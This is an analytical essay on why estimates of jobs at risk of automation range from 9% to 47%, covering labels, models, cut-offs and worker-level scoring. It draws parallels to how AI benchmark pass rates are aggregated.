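# Lessons from the automation exposure dispute for aggregating AI capability evaluations

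## What automation exposure and AI benchmarks measure

Automation exposure is the extent to which AI could do, or greatly speed up, the tasks of a job. Economists estimate it for whole workforces, and bodies such as the OECD use the estimates to describe which workers a new technology may affect. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems. Exposure estimates and benchmark scores are both percentages that combine many small judgments. The method of combining them can matter more than the judgments themselves, as a dispute among researchers in the 2010s showed.

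Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) put the share at 9%, both for the United States and as the average of 21 OECD countries. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) extended the analysis to 32 countries in *Automation, skills use and training* and estimated 14%. The 14% counts jobs with at least a 70% chance of automation (Business Council of British Columbia, *Automation Trends Around the World*, 2018), and the other two studies also drew the line for high risk at 70%. In all three studies, "risk" meant automatability, or whether a machine could technically do the work.

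One team's estimate for the United States was 47% and another's was 9%, although the two teams did not disagree about what machines can do. Frey and Osborne had worked with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford, to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. Both later studies took their information about machines from those labels, either directly or through the scores that Frey and Osborne had computed from them. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) defended their estimate by arguing that, with only one set of labels available, the better model is the one that reproduces those labels best. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, concluded more pessimistically that all the results depend entirely on the experts' hand coding of those 70 occupations.

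Exposure estimates can differ by much more than fivefold, even within one study. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people rate how far language models could speed up American work. By those ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model on its own. Including other generative models and the software that firms might build around them raised the figure to as much as 49%, about sixteen times as high. Both figures are valid because they measure exposure to different sets of tools, but a newspaper could report either as the share of workers "exposed".

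### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks are a good example because they appear in several of these studies. O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks for the occupation and puts its 2024 employment in the United States at 1,613,400. Many of the tasks are typical bookkeeping work, such as reconciling bank transactions, preparing the payroll and drawing up trial balances, but the clerks also answer telephones, take in cash and keep inventory records.

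The economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", a definition quoted in Epoch AI's review of automation forecasts. A job is the work one person does, so a clerk's job combines some of the 28 tasks in some proportion. An occupation is a group of jobs similar enough to share a name. The clerks' occupation includes accounts payable clerks, who handle what a firm owes its suppliers, and accounts receivable clerks, who handle what customers owe the firm. In a small company, one person may do both jobs and the payroll too.

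O\*NET is the US government database behind that entry. Its staff collect information from workers and occupational experts, and since the August 2026 release, described in O\*NET's *What's New?*, such data exist for 912 occupations. The contributors rate each task for importance, relevance and frequency, and describe the abilities a job requires and its working conditions. Among bookkeeping clerks, 67% have face-to-face discussions every day. These data describe the occupation as a whole, so a researcher who uses the averages has a single description for 1.6 million clerks. Frey and Osborne themselves pointed out that the data were not collected to measure automatability.

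In PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adults aged 16 to 65, interviewers ask each worker how often they do certain things on the job, such as negotiating with people, working with colleagues or making calculations, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). OECD's *The background questionnaire of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* acknowledges that the questions do not cover how difficult a task is, how much the job depends on it, or whether the worker usually does it successfully. The questions are also generic, so a clerk can report using a spreadsheet daily but not reconciling a ledger. The 9% and 14% studies used the survey's first cycle, which the 2023 questionnaire follows closely.

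A single description of an occupation can hide differences among its workers, as the clerks' score shows. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 0.98 probability of automation. The experts had not labelled it, so a statistical model estimated the score. Arntz and colleagues replied with figures from another survey of individual workers, in which only 24% of these clerks did their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. This is a good reason not to treat all clerks alike, but it does little to refute the 0.98, because the figures show how many clerks work with other people, not whether the work requires it. For example, a clerk may spend ten minutes each morning with a colleague going over invoices that better software would have matched.

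### What a pass rate is

To measure how well an AI system reconciles accounts, a tester might write 200 items, each with a bank statement, a ledger containing planted errors and an instruction to find them. The tester also decides which software the system may use, how long it may run and how many tries it gets. The system works through the items, and a grader decides whether each piece of work is good enough. The grader can be a program that compares the answer with a known solution, a person with a marking guide, or another AI model. If 150 of the 200 pass, the pass rate is 75%.

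Even this simple fraction depends on how the tester counts repeated tries. If a system has a 50% chance of solving an item on each of three independent tries, a tester who averages over all the tries will report about 50%. A tester who counts an item as solved when any try succeeds will report about 87.5%, since the chance of failing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The higher score is useful if someone can easily pick out the successful try, but otherwise it greatly overstates what the system can do.

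The 75% describes performance on those 200 items under those conditions. Applying it to ledgers in general, or to a bookkeeper's weekly work, requires further inferences, much like the ones economists make to get from task ratings to a share of the workforce.

### From task scores to a headline share

Give every task $i$ in job $j$ a score $s_{ij}$. The score is 1 if AI can do the task or greatly speed it up as things stand, 0 if it cannot, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, if it could do so only with further software or integration. That number is the partial credit. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of the task in the job, for example its share of working time, with the weights of a job adding up to 1. The score of the job is then often

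$$S_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, s_{ij}$$

To turn job scores into a statement about the workforce, choose a cut-off $c$ and count the workers $n_j$ in the jobs that exceed it. The headline share is

$$H = \frac{\sum_{j:\, S_j > c} n_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI can already handle tasks that fill 50% of the clerks' time, could handle another 30% once someone connects it to the firm's accounting system, and cannot help with the remaining 20%. Then $S_j = 0.5 + 0.3\delta$, which is 0.65 with half credit ($\delta = 0.5$). At a cut-off of 0.5, the clerks count as exposed for any $\delta$ above zero, and at 0.7 they count only if $\delta$ is more than two thirds. All 1.6 million clerks enter or leave the total together, which changes $H$ by about one percentage point in a workforce of 160 million. If we instead score each clerk separately, and only the 24% who work without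 meetings or teamwork exceed the cut-off, the occupation contributes about 387,000 people, even though the technology is the same in every case.

Eloundou and colleagues' 3% and 49% are both $H$ with a cut-off of one half. Tasks that need more than the language model get no credit in the 3% figure and full credit in the 49% figure.

Five choices therefore sit inside every headline share, and each has a counterpart in benchmarking.

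| Choice | In the formulas | In an exposure study of clerks | In a bookkeeping benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | what $i$ and $j$ stand for | the occupation, or each clerk's own job | a single test item, or a whole month's books |
| Judge | who sets $s_{ij}$ | a rater: an expert, a survey worker or an AI model | a grader: a program, a person or an AI model |
| Partial credit | $\delta$ | tasks that AI could do only with further software | items that the system passes only with extra tools |
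| Cut-off | $c$ | the score above which clerks count as exposed | the score above which a piece of work passes |
| Weights | $w_{ij}$ and $n_j$ | time per task, workers per occupation | usually every item counts the same |

$S_j$ does not represent the same kind of quantity in every study. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a time-weighted sum like the one above, over 18,796 occupation-task pairs, and warns that even this is not the share of an occupation that will be automated. In Frey and Osborne's study, $S_j$ is the probability that an occupation belongs with those the experts labelled 1, a label they kept for occupations in which they thought every task was automatable. A score of 0.98 for clerks therefore means a 98% probability that the whole job is automatable, not that machines can do 98% of its tasks. Two studies that both use a cut-off of 0.7 may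 be applying it to different quantities.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

"AI can do bookkeeping" might mean that AI can do a bookkeeping task, that it can do a bookkeeper's job, that firms use it for bookkeeping, that it replaces bookkeepers, or that it does harm. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A benchmark comes closest to measuring whether AI can perform a task. Exposure ratings are often weaker evidence of this than they sound, because Eloundou and colleagues, and later Mouchel and colleagues, count a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes a person at equal quality. A clerk who uses AI to reconcile accounts in half the time is still doing the task. Epoch AI rightly criticizes much of the literature for not carefully separating AI that performs a task from AI that makes the worker faster or lets a less skilled worker do it. The claim that AI can do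 the clerk's whole job is stronger still, because it covers every task the clerk does, including those for which nobody has written a test.

Records of AI use exist, but they are incomplete. Mouchel and colleagues compared their ratings with a measure that Anthropic built from the use of its Claude models, and only 7.6% of the matched tasks scored above zero. This understates how widely people use AI. A task needed at least 100 observations to register, the measure left out work done with other companies' systems, and Anthropic's formula gave a score of zero to any task that the 2023 ratings had judged unexposed, however often people used Claude for it.

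Readers of the 47% estimate most often went wrong by treating it as a forecast of job losses, and Frey and Osborne were partly responsible. They wrote in 2013 that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, and in 2018 that the study "wasn't even a prediction". Yet "The Future of Employment" also describes most transport and logistics workers as "likely to be substituted by computer capital" and suggests reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Arntz and colleagues were more careful to distinguish automatability from job loss, including for their own 9% estimate, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers move to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

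Employment data also do not readily show whether AI is replacing workers. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) grouped US occupations by exposure to language models and found that the more exposed ones had lower unemployment throughout the period from January 2010 to August 2025. In the two years before ChatGPT's release, unemployment averaged 4.1% in the more exposed occupations and 5.8% in the comparison group. Because the gap existed before ChatGPT, the 2025 levels alone are not evidence that AI protects jobs. Only a change in the gap could be evidence about replacement, and other causes might explain even that.

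Job replacement and harm can occur separately. A clerk who is replaced but moves to a better job has lost nothing, while an AI system that helps a fraudster forge invoices does damage without taking anyone's job. Similarly, a system that passes a test of finding software flaws has demonstrated a more dangerous capability, but whether anyone is harmed depends on who can use it, what they want and how well defenders are prepared.

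### Opinions and observations

One large weakness of comparing exposure studies with benchmarks is that exposure studies mostly collect opinions about what machines could do. Frey and Osborne's experts had to judge whether machines could do a job "conditional on the availability of big data", and Wolters objects that this describes a hypothetical world. On that reading, the label for taxi drivers meant that machines could replace them if vast data on roads, weather and driver behaviour were available. Eloundou and colleagues asked people and GPT-4, and Mouchel and colleagues asked seven AI models. None of these raters had to watch a machine do the work they were rating.

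A benchmark records what a system did, which is much better evidence of how it performs on those tasks than anyone's opinion, even an expert's. But testers choose the tasks, and they tend to choose ones that fit in a file and have an answer a grader can check. O\*NET's task list is at least meant to cover the whole occupation. Researchers have tried to combine the strengths of both by linking benchmark results to the abilities that O\*NET records for each occupation. In the work by Felten and colleagues that Epoch AI reviews, the researchers first drew these links themselves, with advice from computer science doctoral students, and later took them from a crowdsourced survey. So although the benchmark scores in that work are observations, their links to occupations still rest on opinion.

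## How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Frey and Osborne wanted to know how many jobs machines could do with technology that most firms had yet to adopt. They could not learn this from past employment figures, so they adapted a method from economists who had studied which American jobs could move abroad. Some of those economists had scored each occupation by hand from its O\*NET description, while others had computed a ranking from O\*NET's standard ratings. *The Future of Employment* lists drawbacks of both approaches. People who score by hand may fit the scores to what they already believe, and others often cannot reproduce their judgments. Computed rankings have produced odd results, such as placing lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to send abroad and data entry keyers among the hardest.

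Frey and Osborne used a statistical model and O\*NET ratings to extend their 70 hand-made labels to all 702 occupations in the study. Those occupations accounted for 138.44 million jobs, about 97% of US employment in 2010.

### The 70 labels

For each of the 70 occupations, Frey, Osborne and the machine-learning researchers looked over O\*NET's job description and task list. They asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They allowed for the work to be simplified somewhat, as when builders assemble parts of a house in a factory so that a robot doesn't have to cope with the irregular ground and changing weather of a building site. They labelled only the occupations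 they felt most sure about.

Thirty-seven occupations got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and technical writers. The 33 that got a 0 included surgeons, clergy, plumbers and economists. Lawyers also got a 0, even though Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over legal research, because legal work also takes creative and social skill. An occupation in which machines could do nine tenths of the work could therefore get the same label as one in which they could do none of it.

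Giving an occupation a 1, on the other hand, is a very strong claim, and Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubt that the researchers knew enough about the jobs to make it. Their main example is accountants and auditors, who got a 1. O\*NET's 17 tasks for this occupation include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to a firm's financial operations. Coelli and Borland add that experts usually regard interpreting a firm's performance as beyond AI. That part of the objection is weaker now that AI systems can interpret accounts, but the researchers were judging the equipment of 2013. By their own rule, they should have given the occupation a 0 if even one task was beyond that equipment.

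The condition about big data also made some jobs look easier to automate than they were. Economists class 13 of the occupations labelled 1, such as cost estimators and claims adjusters, as non-routine thinking work. Coelli and Borland found that 12 of these have average or higher O\*NET ratings for "getting information". If a claims adjuster spends much of the week finding out what happened, a label that assumes the data is already available leaves out much of the job.

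Frey and Osborne also don't explain in their 2013 paper how the researchers combined their opinions. A unanimous verdict and a narrow majority could both have become a 1, and the model would have treated them the same. Coelli and Borland also suspect that machine-learning researchers overrate machine learning. The blog Prawns and Probability (2016) makes the similar point that few people go into AI research without believing that AI is important. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody tested it on these researchers. A second panel of, say, accountants and nurses could easily have labelled the same 70 occupations as a check.

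### Extending the labels to 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne thought that machines could already do almost any task, given enough data, unless it involved one of three bottlenecks: perceiving and handling irregular objects, creativity, and social intelligence. They chose nine O\*NET variables to measure how much of each an occupation needs. They used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces for perception and manipulation; originality and knowledge of the fine arts for creativity; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others for social intelligence.

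Eight of the nine characteristics are ratings of the level a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates quickly is medium, and performing open-heart surgery is high. For the ninth, cramped space, O\*NET records how often workers have to work in it. Coelli and Borland count 246 characteristics in O\*NET and find no detailed justification for choosing these nine. They suggest that complex problem-solving or design could also have represented creativity.

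The model that connects the ratings to the labels is a Gaussian process classifier, which works by similarity. If an occupation's ratings resemble those of occupations with a 1, the model gives it a high probability of being automatable, and if they resemble those of occupations with a 0, a low one. Closer matches count for more. Perkio, in *The Future of Work*, a student project that Osborne supervised, writes the measure of similarity that performed best in the 2013 study as

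$$k(x, x') = \gamma^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x')^\top M (x-x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the lists of ratings for two occupations, $\gamma$ sets the overall scale, and $M$ sets how much a difference in each rating matters. The similarity is greatest when the ratings are identical and falls towards zero as they diverge. From these similarities and the 70 labels, the model computes a score $f$ for each occupation, and a second formula turns the score into a probability:

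$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a score of about 3.9 gives the bookkeeping clerks' 0.98. (The full calculation also allows for uncertainty about $f$, which pulls probabilities towards 0.5.)

A simpler method, logit regression, multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds the results, so more originality always moves the probability in the same direction. The Gaussian process is more flexible and can let one rating matter only when another is high. That suits the idea of a bottleneck, since a job that needs a surgeon's dexterity should be hard to automate even if it involves little persuasion. Coelli and Borland question whether the model captured this, and 70 examples are few for finding such thresholds across nine ratings at once.

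When an occupation resembles none of the labelled ones, its probability moves towards 0.5. Mathematicians, for instance, scored 0.48 in a two-variable model that Perkio built from the same labels, because few labelled occupations had similar ratings. A score near 0.5 may therefore mean that the model had few similar occupations to learn from.

### The test on hidden labels

To check the model, Frey and Osborne picked half of the 70 occupations at random, fitted the model to their labels and had it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this 100 times. They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a hidden occupation labelled 1 than to one labelled 0. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Gaussian process averaged 0.894 and the logit model 0.827.

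This is good evidence that the labels followed a pattern and that the nine ratings capture much of it, but not that the labels were right. *Prawns and Probability* describes the trained classifier as a machine for making the predictions that the labelers would have made themselves. If the labelers overrated what machines could do in offices, a model with a perfect AUC would overrate it too. *Visions of Automation* says the 47% holds only if the bottlenecks are the right ones and machines can do everything else, O\*NET describes jobs adequately, nothing went wrong with the training labels, and the algorithm generalized well from them. The test on hidden labels mainly provides evidence about the last condition.

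The test covered only occupations that the researchers were confident about labelling. Frey and Osborne argued that this restriction reduced the risk of subjective bias, and it may well have made the labels more consistent. But the hidden half came from the same 70 occupations, and the model then had to rate 632 others, including many that the researchers may have left out because they were unsure. Nobody knows whether it would have scored 0.894 on those. Frey and Osborne also inferred from the test that a slightly different choice of 70 would have changed little. That is plausible if the replacements were equally clear cases, but much less so if they were occupations the researchers would have argued over.

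Perkio reran the test with other O\*NET ratings and found that originality alone (AUC 0.880) predicted the hidden labels about as well as all nine variables together (0.871). The 0.871 is lower than the published 0.894 because Perkio used a simpler approximation. With 35 occupations in each test, the difference between 0.880 and 0.871 hardly matters. The variables hold much less separate information than one would expect from nine, either because the researchers were mostly judging how much originality a job requires or because the ratings rise and fall together.

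The probabilities for individual occupations are also less stable than one might expect from a good AUC. Perkio's preferred model used originality and service orientation, which is O\*NET's term for actively looking for ways to help people. It gave telemarketers 0.59, compared with 0.99 in the 2013 study, accountants 0.51 instead of 0.94, and retail salespersons 0.30 instead of 0.92. Some of the difference may come from the approximation, so these are not better estimates, but they show how much a probability can change while the labels stay the same.

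### Dexterity as a bottleneck

In *The Future of Employment*, high-risk occupations (those with an automation probability above 0.7) require more dexterity on average than low-risk ones (below 0.3). If dexterity holds automation back, they should require less.

| Average rating | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
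| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

Coelli and Borland compared each rating with the labels and with the probabilities. The six creative and social ratings were lower in the more automatable occupations, as the theory predicts. The three manipulation ratings had no clear relation to the 70 labels, and across 698 occupations they rose with the probability of automation. Logit models did not resolve this conflict with the theory, so Coelli and Borland blame the labelling.

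Comparing one rating at a time probably overstates the problem, though. Sewing machine operators need nimble hands and little persuasion, while chief executives need the reverse, so a comparison of dexterity alone also picks up the effect of persuasion. In Coelli and Borland's logit model with all nine ratings together, manual dexterity and cramped spaces did make a label of 1 less likely, as Frey and Osborne supposed, but finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely. Coelli and Borland warn that the ratings overlap, and with only 70 occupations none of these individual effects is very reliable. The labels fit the creative and social bottlenecks well, but it is much less certain that they fit the manipulation bottleneck.

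### From probabilities to a share of jobs

Frey and Osborne then sorted the occupations into three groups, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, and added up the jobs in each. The high-risk group had 47% of employment (roughly 65 million jobs), the medium-risk group 19% and the low-risk group 33%.

Coelli and Borland call the choice of cut-off necessarily arbitrary, and they recalculated the high-risk share using several other cut-offs. They also replaced the Gaussian process with two logit models, one of which included nonlinear and interaction terms. Because they used slightly different employment data, the published 47% appears as 48.2% in their results.

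| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Simple logit | Logit with extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the headline share, even with the same labels and model. At 0.7, both logit models give a higher share than the Gaussian process, so 47% is not the largest figure these labels can produce.

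A small difference in probability can decide whether an occupation's jobs count towards the 47%. The researchers labelled drivers of light delivery trucks 1, but the model gave them 0.69, just below the cut-off of 0.7, so none of their jobs count. Six other occupations labelled 1 also fell below 0.7, including surveyors and city bus drivers. By contrast, waiters rose to 0.94 and hunters and trappers to 0.77 despite labels of 0. The cut-off also discards the size of the probability. Suppose two occupations have a million workers each and probabilities of 0.69 and 0.71. The cut-off counts one million jobs, while the expected number, taking the probabilities at face value, is 1.4 million.

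The count also treats everyone in an occupation alike. Frey and Osborne acknowledged in 2013 that they had not captured variation within occupations. They later argued that this variation probably matters little, but the studies behind the 9% and 14% figures dispute that.

### Correcting the labels

Frey and Osborne accepted that some labels would be wrong. They treated each label as a noisy measurement of whether the job was truly automatable, and expected to correct mistakes using the O\*NET ratings. In 2018 they gave waiters as an example. The experts had thought the job safe, but the model classified it as automatable. By their account, the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the model right in 2016.

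One such chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but not that machines can do everything waiters do elsewhere, which is what a label of 1 was supposed to mean. The example also fits poorly with the test on hidden labels, where a high probability for waiters counts as an error because their label is 0. Both arguments can hold if most labels are right and a few are wrong, but then telling the wrong labels from the model's mistakes requires outside evidence. The same process lowered surveyors to 0.38 and judicial law clerks to 0.41, and Osborne and Frey do not say whether those were corrections too.

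The ratings can plausibly correct an isolated labeling error, because similar occupations with better labels outweigh it, but not a bias that runs through all the labels. The objection about optimistic experts is therefore more serious than the one about accountants, even though there is less evidence for it.

### A decade or two

Osborne and Frey also defended the estimate in 2018 by writing that they had given no timeline and had estimated only what was technically possible. In the 2013 paper, they did say that wages, regulation and public resistance would affect the pace of automation, and that they had not accounted for these factors. But they also described the high-risk jobs as automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and repeated the phrase in the conclusion with the words "relatively soon". That is a timeline, though a hedged one, so Coelli and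 Borland were not unfair in summarizing the finding as covering the next 10 to 20 years.

The procedure could not have produced the estimate of a decade or two. The researchers answered a question about state-of-the-art equipment, the ratings described jobs as they were around 2010, and a classifier's probability has no unit of time. The estimate looks more like Frey and Osborne's own judgment of how long the bottlenecks would last. They also inferred two waves of automation from the results, because most occupations had probabilities near 0 or 1 and few lay between. Coelli and Borland think this pattern is much more likely to be an artefact of the type of model and the nearly even split of labels. Osborne and Frey defend it as a sign of the model's confidence, which its success in predicting hidden labels supports. Even if they are right, the model's confidence is about which label an occupation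 would get, and is not evidence of when a machine will do the work.

Frey has not kept to the cautious reading either. In 2018 he denied that the study was a prediction, but seven years after its publication he told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The procedure supports a narrower claim, that 47% of American jobs in 2010 were in occupations that a model rated at least 70% likely to belong with the occupations one group of researchers considered fully automatable.

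## Why later studies put the figure at 9% or 14%

Economists usually explain the lower figures by saying that machines automate tasks, not occupations. Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score. The later studies scored each worker's job separately and found that many people in high-risk occupations also do things that machines can't. This explanation is well supported, but it probably accounts for less of the gap than its proponents think. The later studies also changed the data and the statistical model, and those changes can lower the headline share by themselves.

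### Scoring workers one by one

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn started from Frey and Osborne's finished probabilities rather than the 70 labels behind them. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they matched the probabilities by occupation to American workers in the PIAAC survey, then fitted a model to predict each worker's probability from their survey answers. Most of the predictors were tasks, such as selling, working with colleagues or influencing people. The predictors also included the worker's sex, education, income and test scores, and the firm's size and sector. The model's prediction for each worker then replaced the occupation's probability, and 9% of American workers had a predicted probability of at least 0.7.

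The later studies used a fractional model, which is trained on values between 0 and 1, whereas a binary model is trained on yes-or-no labels. Both can weight and add up a worker's answers, as logit regression does.

Matching the probabilities to workers was difficult because the American records in PIAAC give only the first two digits of the international occupation code. Bookkeeping clerks, stock clerks and transport clerks all share the digits 43, for example, so the code doesn't distinguish them. Arntz and colleagues entered each worker several times, once for every probability that might apply. They fitted the model, gave more weight to the probabilities closer to its predictions, and repeated this until the weights settled. This is a standard way to handle missing data, but it means the model's predictions helped set the scores it was fitted to.

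When Arntz and colleagues gave workers Frey and Osborne's probabilities directly, most scores were very high or very low. Their model's predictions for the same workers were much closer to the middle. They attribute the difference to the interactive work that people in high-risk occupations often do. For example, retail salespersons have a 92% probability of automation, but only 4% of them do no face-to-face work with colleagues or customers. However, selling raises the probability of automation in Arntz and colleagues' own model, which weakens this example.

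Predictions would also have moved towards the middle if the survey had simply been a poor guide to automatability. Let $y$ be the score a worker starts with, $x$ the worker's answers, and $\hat y$ the average score of workers who give the same answers, which is what the model tries to estimate. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat y) + E[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)]$$

The last term is the variation that the answers don't explain. The larger it is, the less the predictions vary. Real differences between jobs can make it large, but so can vague questions and careless answers. Two clerks with identical duties may disagree about whether they "negotiate" every week or hardly ever.

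The model also used no data on how automatable individual jobs were. It identified which tasks distinguish high-scoring occupations from low-scoring ones, and Arntz and colleagues assumed that the same tasks distinguish workers within an occupation. This is plausible, but they had no expert judgments of individual jobs to check it against.

### From 38% to 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the risk of automation*, tried to isolate the effect of differences within occupations. They reported that accounting for these differences, all else equal, lowers the share of American jobs at high risk from 38% to 9%.

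In *Digitalization and the Future of Work*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) reused the model they had already estimated and changed only the task data they fed into it, keeping the same survey, coefficients and cut-off. The model gave 9% with each worker's own tasks and 38% with the median tasks of the worker's occupation. They therefore attribute 29 points of the 38-point gap between 47% and 9% to differences within occupations, and the other nine points to data and method.

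The comparison isn't enough to support that attribution because both figures come from the same fractional model, so they don't show what a binary model would have given with the same workers. Using medians may also have exaggerated the effect.

Suppose that three clerks each do one hard-to-automate task every day: one negotiates, one trains new staff and one gives presentations. Score each daily task as 1 and each task a clerk never does as 0, and let the model compute

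$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.5 - 1.5h)}}$$

where $h$ is the sum of the three task scores. Each clerk has $h = 1$ and therefore $P = 0.5$, so none of them exceeds 0.7. But two of the three clerks never negotiate, so the median score for negotiating is 0, and the same goes for training and presenting. The median clerk has $h = 0$ and $P = 0.82$, and all three clerks now count as high-risk. If we use means instead, each task gets a third, $h$ is 1 again and nobody counts.

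Arntz and colleagues describe real occupations in much the same way. They think workers in seemingly automatable occupations specialize in different hard-to-automate tasks. If so, the median describes these workers badly, and 38% is too high. But Frey and Osborne used O\*NET's ratings, which are averages, rather than medians from PIAAC, so we can't infer from the fall from 38% to 9% how far their 47% would have fallen if they had scored workers individually. We could easily find out how much of the 38% comes from the median by feeding occupation means into the same model.

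### The OECD's 14%

In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini went back to the 70 original labels. They used the Canadian part of PIAAC, the largest national sample, whose four-digit codes distinguish 440 occupations. This let them match labels to workers much more exactly than Arntz and colleagues could. They then fitted a model to the labels, using survey questions close to Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks, and applied the coefficients to workers in all 32 countries.

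The average was 14%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia. The figure for the United States was 10%. The two later studies therefore almost agree about American workers, although one used Frey and Osborne's computed probabilities and the other used only the labels. Much of the apparent disagreement between 9% and 14% comes from averaging over different countries.

The 14% figure has also held up fairly well. *Who is at risk of automation?*, a master's thesis by Temizel (2020), checked whether Canada was the best country on which to train the model, and again found 14% across 33 countries and 10% for the United States. *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market* (Pouliakas, 2018) used a similar method with another survey, the European Skills and Jobs Survey, and put 14% of employees in the European Union at very high risk. So the low figures don't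 depend on PIAAC. But all of these studies rely on workers' own answers about their tasks, and could share the weaknesses of such answers.

The median job in the OECD study had a 48% probability of automation. Osborne and Frey cite this as a sign that the study found a lot of automatability after all. It may equally be a sign that the model had trouble telling jobs apart. A binary model with uninformative predictors gives everybody roughly the proportion of yes labels in its training data. Of the 70 occupations, 37 had a label of 1, which is 53%. (The exact proportion in the Canadian sample depends on how many workers each occupation had.)

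A further 32% of jobs had probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7. The OECD describes these as likely to change significantly because machines will take over some of their tasks. The model doesn't support that description, because it estimates the probability that a whole job can be automated, not the share of its tasks that can be. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise the OECD's share from 14% to 46%, compared with 64% for Frey and Osborne's probabilities at 0.5.

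### New labels from Austria

Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) collected their own labels for *The future of employment revisited*, so they could vary the model and the unit of analysis separately. In December 2017 and January 2018, they surveyed 35 people (21 machine-learning experts and academics, and 14 representatives of Austrian companies). For each of 99 common occupations, they asked whether algorithms or mobile robots would replace its characteristic tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years".

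This is a much easier condition to meet than Frey and Osborne's, which required machines to be able to do every task. For bookkeeping clerks, 93% of those who answered said yes. For accountants it was 63%, for lawyers 30% and for waiters 18%. (The waiters are awkward for Osborne and Frey, who had used them as their example of the model correcting the experts.)

Lorenz and colleagues fitted the fractional model to the proportion of yes votes. For the binary model, they used only occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed. They trained both on German workers, because the German records in PIAAC have four-digit codes, and then predicted scores for Austrian workers. These are the shares of Austrian workers with a score above 0.7:

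| | Each worker's own tasks | Median tasks of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Binary model | 45% | not reported |
| Fractional model | 12% | 20% |

Replacing the occupation's median tasks with each worker's own lowers the share by eight points under the fractional model. Switching from the binary model to the fractional one lowers it by 33 points when both use each worker's own tasks. "Tasks, not occupations" is therefore not the whole explanation, since the binary model also used individual tasks and did not give a low figure.

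The 45% is close to Frey and Osborne's 47% only by coincidence, because the experts, the country and the question were all different.

The two rows of the table differ in more than the type of model. Only 45 of the 99 occupations reached 75% agreement, and the binary model excluded the rest, including accountants and software developers. Lorenz and colleagues tried other levels of agreement with the logit model behind the 45% and with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another classification method. The occupation counts below for 50% and 90% agreement are derived from their published votes, with two ties counted as no.

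| Agreement required | Occupations with a label | Labelled yes | High-risk share, logit | High-risk share, LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 37 | 24% | 25% |
| 75% | 45 | 16 | 45% | 48% |
| 90% | 12 | 4 | 57% | 54% |

The proportion of yes labels barely changes, from 37% in the first row to 36% in the second and 33% in the third, yet the high-risk share more than doubles from the first row to the last. A model trained only on clear cases gives confident predictions for everyone, including accountants, about whom the experts disagreed. Frey and Osborne also labelled only the occupations they felt sure about, so the same effect may have raised their 47%.

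When Lorenz and colleagues put the contested occupations back in but kept yes-or-no labels, the share fell from 45% to 24%. Using the proportion of votes instead of the majority verdict lowered it to 12%. So nearly two thirds of the 33-point difference between the two models came from leaving out the contested occupations, and the rest came from the choice between yes-or-no and fractional labels. The split might be different if the changes were made in the other order, starting with a fractional model fitted to just the 45 agreed occupations.

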